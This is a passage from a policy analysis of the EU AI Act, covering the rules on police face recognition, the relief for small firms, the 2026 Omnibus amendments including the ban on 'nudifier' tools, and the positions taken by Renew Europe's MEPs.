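| Urgent live use | Police may ask for approval during or after use | None | Police must ask within 24 hours |
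| Live identification by others | No ban | Full ban | No ban in the AI Act, but data protection law applies |
| Searching recordings | High-risk use, no special approval | Ban, except for police with a court's approval in cases of serious crime | High-risk use; approval needed to search for a known suspect |

Article 5 of the final Act allows the police to identify people in real time for three purposes. The first is to search for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify people suspected of offences listed in the Act, which include murder, rape and armed robbery.

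Police can use live face recognition only if their country passes its own law allowing it. Countries can set stricter rules than the Act or allow no live use at all. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approval must limit when and where the police use the system and whom they look for. In an emergency the police can start before they have approval, but if the court or authority refuses it, they must stop at once and delete the data.

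Article 26(10) sets looser rules for face recognition in recordings. Police searching for a suspected or convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval, beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The article applies to any criminal offence, but it forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person.

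Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and a camera records his face. The police do not know his name, so they compare the image with their database of photographs. This is a first identification and needs no approval. The software suggests a match, but the police need other evidence before they can arrest him, because both articles forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output.

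The police now have a suspect and want to trace him through a week of recordings from the railway station. They must request approval no later than 48 hours after they begin. If they want to use the station's cameras to look for him live that evening, Article 5 applies. National law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve the search for this man, at this station, for a limited period. The request could succeed because armed robbery is on the list of crimes. If he had stolen a bicycle without using force, the police could still search the recordings but not look for him live.

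### Hahn's protest and the arguments over the result

In January 2024 Hahn accused the Council of changing the deal. By her account in Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, the written text of 22 December let police use face recognition on recordings without a court's approval, which the negotiators had not agreed to. She called it an "attack on civil rights". Table.Media reported that she blamed the Spanish presidency of the Council, which had drafted the text.

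The final wording mostly supports her. The European Parliament's summary of the December deal limited searches of recordings to people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but Article 26(10) has no such limit. The summary also mentioned prior judicial authorisation, but the article allows authorisation to be requested afterwards, lets an administrative authority grant it instead of a court, and exempts first identifications. The exceptions for live use also grew to include missing persons in general, whom the summary had not mentioned, although the plenary had rejected the EPP's amendment on missing children.

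Her wording was too broad in one respect, since police looking for a known suspect do need approval. It is also hard to prove that the Council broke an agreement. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that some articles had no agreed text when the talks ended, and EDRi pointed out the next day, in *EU AI Act* (2023), that nobody had defined a serious crime. Not every change favoured the police. The final Act lists three fewer offences than the text the Council tabled in the trilogue, and it gives the police 24 hours instead of 48 to request approval for urgent live use.

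Human rights groups objected to the compromise itself. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said of the deal that the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said the EU had taken its first steps to legalise live face recognition. Tudorache maintained that the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. He has the stronger legal argument, since live identification still needs a national law and the Act adds conditions that such a law must meet. The critics' political point is harder to answer, because the Act now gives governments a list of purposes that the EU considers acceptable. Breyer had warned before the trilogue that governments use exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

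Renew Europe's members disagreed about the result. Melchior writes that "we took a stand and closed these loopholes", so that the police must have a mandate before they track anyone. That overstates what the Parliament achieved, because the Commission's draft already required approval for live use, and the final Act requires no approval for a first identification from recordings. In February 2024, Hahn still regarded the rules as infringing fundamental rights, according to Portfolio's *First in the world and surrounded by debates* (2024).

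Article 5 has applied since February 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10), according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Until those duties apply, only national law and the EU's existing data protection rules for the police govern searches of recordings.

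## Lighter rules for business, from the 2024 Act to the 2026 amendments

The delay to the rules on searching recordings was a side effect of easing the rules for business, which Renew Europe had wanted from the start. When the committees adopted their text in May 2023, Svenja Hahn told Renew Europe's press service that it defied "conservative surveillance wishes and left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". Her priority had been regulatory sandboxes. In Renew Europe's statement on the final vote in March 2024, she added the way the Act classifies risks and its definition of AI as two more successes. The definition is in line with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Japan.

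### A small firm with a hiring tool

Suppose a firm with 40 employees and a yearly turnover of €4 million sells software that helps employers handle job applications. It first needs to know whether its product counts as AI. The Commission's proposal listed techniques, including statistical methods and logic-based programming, and the list was long enough to cover a good deal of ordinary software. The final Act drops the list and closely follows the OECD's definition, covering a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The firm's software is therefore AI if it learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer, but not if it just applies a rule written by a programmer, such as rejecting applicants without a driving licence.

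Hahn said that the shared definition ensures international compatibility. A firm selling abroad may have fewer arguments over terms, but American or Japanese law can still set quite different requirements for the same product.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission wanted to treat everything on the list as high-risk, but Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

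- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal traits. It could apply to a tool that converts CVs into a common format, but not to one that ranks the applicants.

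The firm itself decides whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Under the Parliament's stricter text of June 2023, the firm would have had to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to object. The governments had also wanted an exemption, so Renew Europe can claim only part of the credit for it.

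If the tool ranks applicants, the full high-risk duties apply. The firm must manage the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and security. It can certify its compliance without an outside inspector, as Tudorache had wanted.

The Act makes several concessions to small and medium-sized companies, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees. They can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and pay lower fees for outside inspections, where these are required. The concession on fines involves the largest sums. A big company that breaks the high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

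Before it sells the tool, the firm can apply to a regulatory sandbox. The Commission had let governments decide whether to have one, but the Parliament wanted to make sandboxes compulsory. Under the final Act, every country must set one up or take part in a joint one. The firm and the authority agree on a plan for what the firm will test, for how long and with what safeguards. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. Officials advise on legal problems during development and write a report at the end, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies. If the firm follows the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act. It is still liable for damage, for example to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects during the trial.

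The original timetable made the sandboxes less useful than this suggests. Countries had until 2 August 2026 to open them, and the high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. If a country waited until the deadline, the firm could not have used a sandbox there to prepare before the duties started.

The main objection to giving small firms relief is that a job applicant rejected because of a biased ranking suffers the same harm whether the firm behind it has 40 employees or 40,000. Tudorache argued in 2023 that the law could give start-ups and small firms "space to grow and innovate" while protecting fundamental rights. His argument is fairly convincing for the sandboxes and the simpler paperwork, because small firms must still meet the same requirements on data, oversight and accuracy as large ones. Lower fines deter less, but a fine of €15 million would bankrupt most small firms. The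 argument is weaker for Article 6(3), which removes the requirements altogether based on the provider's own judgment, a danger Renew Europe itself raised in 2025.

### The vote of 13 March 2024

The Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In the roll call, 80 members of Renew Europe voted in favour, 2 voted against, 7 abstained and 13 did not vote. Abir Al-Sahlani of Sweden's Centre Party was one of the two who voted against.

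Renew Europe was a little less united behind the law than the two largest groups, although one of its members had negotiated it. About 90% of its voting members supported the Act, compared with 97% in the EPP and 99% in the S&D. A roll call does not record motives, so the nine dissenters may have objected to the burden on business, the face recognition rules that Hahn had protested against, or something else. Hahn said she had "strived for an even more innovation-friendly regulation" but thought it important that developers now had a legal framework.

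### A new Parliament and a smaller group

After the June 2024 election, Michael McNamara became the group's leading negotiator on AI in the civil liberties committee. He is an Irish barrister who won his seat as an independent and sits with Renew Europe. According to the Irish news site Gript, he has since joining the Parliament co-chaired the working group that monitors how the EU implements and enforces the AI Act. When the Commission proposed to amend the Act, he became the committee's rapporteur, as Tudorache had been. He said he wanted changes that "genuinely simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards".

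His co-rapporteur in the internal market committee was Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the centre-right EPP, which had held neither post in the previous Parliament. The EPP also needed the liberals less than before. By June 2026 Renew Europe was down to 77 of the 718 sitting members, while the EPP and the three groups to its right had 377, enough for a majority.

The group set out its position in two documents in 2025. One, a policy paper on AI, called for clear prohibitions on AI systems that "nudify" people or make sexual content without their consent, according to a later press release (Martens-Preiss, 2026).

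The other, Renew Europe's *Digital Package* (2025), was a letter to Ursula von der Leyen, sent a week before the Commission published its proposals. Hahn and McNamara signed it together with Valérie Hayer, the group's French president, and two colleagues. They supported simplification, "particularly for smaller actors", but most of the letter is about changes they opposed. They did not want the EU to narrow its definition of personal data, or to let companies train AI on sensitive data, such as health data, by citing a "legitimate interest".

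Their one specific concern about the AI Act was the Commission's plan to end the registration of systems that escape high-risk status under Article 6(3). They warned in the letter that providers could then exempt themselves "without any public trace or scrutiny". The hiring firm, for example, could wrongly decide that its ranking tool was exempt, and no public record would show that the tool existed.

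### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission published the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties because the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The Parliament preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. Its committees backed this position in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The plenary then adopted it by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

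The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. These were the main changes:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
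| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law, with AI requirements added to it |
| Sexual images without consent | No explicit ban | Ban, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| Relief for small firms | Up to 250 employees | Partly extended to "small mid-caps", with up to 750 |
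| Systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Registration | Registration, which the Commission had wanted to drop |

The hiring firm gains sixteen months before the duties apply to its ranking tool. It also gains at least four months between the opening of a sandbox and the start of the duties, but that is a short time to apply, agree on a plan, run tests and correct the problems they reveal. If the firm grows to 300 employees, it will keep some of the relief it would have lost under the original Act.

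### Machinery and the campaign against double regulation

Hahn was again the group's negotiator in IMCO, and her priority was what she called the double regulation of industrial AI. For example, a robot arm may have an AI camera that stops it when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, its manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Now only the Machinery Regulation applies. Bracy explains in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

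Hahn had wanted the same solution for more sectors and blamed the member states when she did not get it, but the idea also met opposition inside the Parliament. In Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak argued that exempting medical devices, toys and smartwatches would replace one standard for high-risk AI with twelve. She attributed the plan to the German Christian Democrats, whose leader, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, had promised chief executives he would try to exempt industrial AI.

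A week before the deal, a twelve-hour session had failed. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* accuses the EPP and "part of Renew" of putting industry's exemption above the ban on sexual deepfakes. Greens/EFA is a rival group, but Renew's own statements also suggest a difference of emphasis. Hahn celebrated "taking Machinery products out of the AI Act", while McNamara called the result "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

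### Who won the ban on "nudifiers"

In the winter of 2025–26, several thousand users of the social network X used its AI, Grok, to make sexual images of women and sometimes minors without their consent. EU law covered such images only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency, and McNamara told Euronews (2026) that people saw the Omnibus as a chance to close the gap.

The new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It also covers general image generators, which companies must equip with adequate technical safeguards against such use or keep off the EU market. Businesses, public bodies and others that use a system professionally to make such images are also subject to the ban, but people who use one for purely private purposes are not.

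Renew claimed credit for the ban on "nudifiers". Rolland-Calligaro (2026), in *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"*, calls the ban "an amendment tabled by Renew", and in Petre (2026), *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules*, McNamara says that "Renew pushed for it and we got it over the line". The Greens attribute the ban to their own amendment. Both groups may be right, since several groups can table similar amendments.

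The record supports a more modest version of Renew Europe's claim. The Commission had not proposed a ban, the group's 2025 paper had asked for one, and McNamara raised the idea on the day he became rapporteur. However, the lead members left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Meanwhile, France and Spain proposed a ban in the Council, in comments in a document of 11 February 2026 cited in Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reported that the Council's draft mandate then included the ban, with German and Slovak support. Parliament and the Council both favoured the ban before the trilogue, so it would probably have passed without any one of these sponsors.

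Rolland-Calligaro also writes that the Omnibus "does not lower the bar for user protection standards" and that it delays some provisions by three to four months. The delay of three to four months applies to the labelling of AI content. Rolland-Calligaro does not mention the delays of sixteen and twelve months for high-risk systems. Job applicants will have to wait until December 2027 for most of the protection they were due to receive under the Act from August 2026.

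Renew Europe could have emphasised the registration duty more. It had asked the Commission in a letter not to abolish the duty, and the final deal kept it. The letter is good evidence that the group wanted a safeguard as well as lighter rules for business, though it does not prove that the group's request was why the duty survived.

### The French abstentions and the critics

On 16 June 2026 the Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows 57 members of Renew Europe in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. Al-Sahlani, who had opposed the Act in 2024, voted for the amendments. The Council of the European Union adopted them on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026).

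Most of Renew Europe's French delegation abstained, according to *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026), including Grégory Allione of Macron's party, Renaissance. Across all groups, 57 of the 73 French members who voted abstained, many of them Socialists. Their reasons are unclear. Renew Europe had complained in the debate that the simplification did not go far enough, according to Agence Europe, and the conservative ECR abstained for that reason. That is unlikely to have motivated the Socialists, though, so the French members may have had several reasons. Opposition to the ban on sexual deepfakes is an unlikely one, since the French government had proposed the ban.

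Critics on the right thought Renew Europe had settled for too little. After an earlier vote on the package, the ECR Group complained in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* that the EPP and Renew Europe's votes did not match what they said about red tape. The technology industry was also dissatisfied. Bracy quotes the trade association CCIA calling the delay the "bare minimum" and DIGITALEUROPE regretting that medical device makers, 95% of them small or medium-sized, would still face two sets of rules.

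On the other side, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though most of the Greens voted for the deal. The consumer organisation BEUC warned of "dangerous loopholes" and was particularly worried that the Commission could later weaken safeguards through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts without a full legislative procedure.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the hiring firm, because nearly all the same duties will apply to it from December 2027. The change is more substantial for the maker of the robot arm, which is now regulated under a different law.

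### The group's line in November 2026

Renew Europe has continued to ask for lighter rules. On 11 November 2026, two days before EU leaders met to discuss AI, some of its members visited JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. In Renew Europe's *Beating AI defeatism* (2026), the Portuguese liberal João Cotrim de Figueiredo said that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 78% for America and 11% for China. He called for massive investment and further simplification, because "we cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder". Bart Groothuis, of the Dutch VVD, wanted the EU to amend its data protection laws to help research. A year earlier, the group's leaders had written to von der Leyen mainly to defend those laws. The two positions are compatible if the amendments are narrow enough, but Groothuis did not say which changes he wanted.

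Researchers at the site told the visitors that two European companies had hoped to train a rival to an American model on JUPITER. State aid rules prevented this because the machine is publicly funded. The story supports the group's demand for privately led "AI gigafactories", but it is not evidence against the AI Act, which had nothing to do with the refusal.

The day before the visit, the group had held a seminar in the Parliament on chatbots that harm children, a subject on which it wants stricter rules. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) describes the proposed EU KIDS Act, under which companies would have to keep children away from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships and are likely to make them emotionally dependent. The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 and who believes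 chatbots on Character.AI contributed to his death. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member, wanted companies to test how their chatbots behave after weeks of conversation, when a child may have come to trust them. McNamara said that the people who design a chatbot's responses to a lonely or distressed child should be able to explain how they tested for the risks. The seminar also raised the question of how easily families can obtain redress, which has been open since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.
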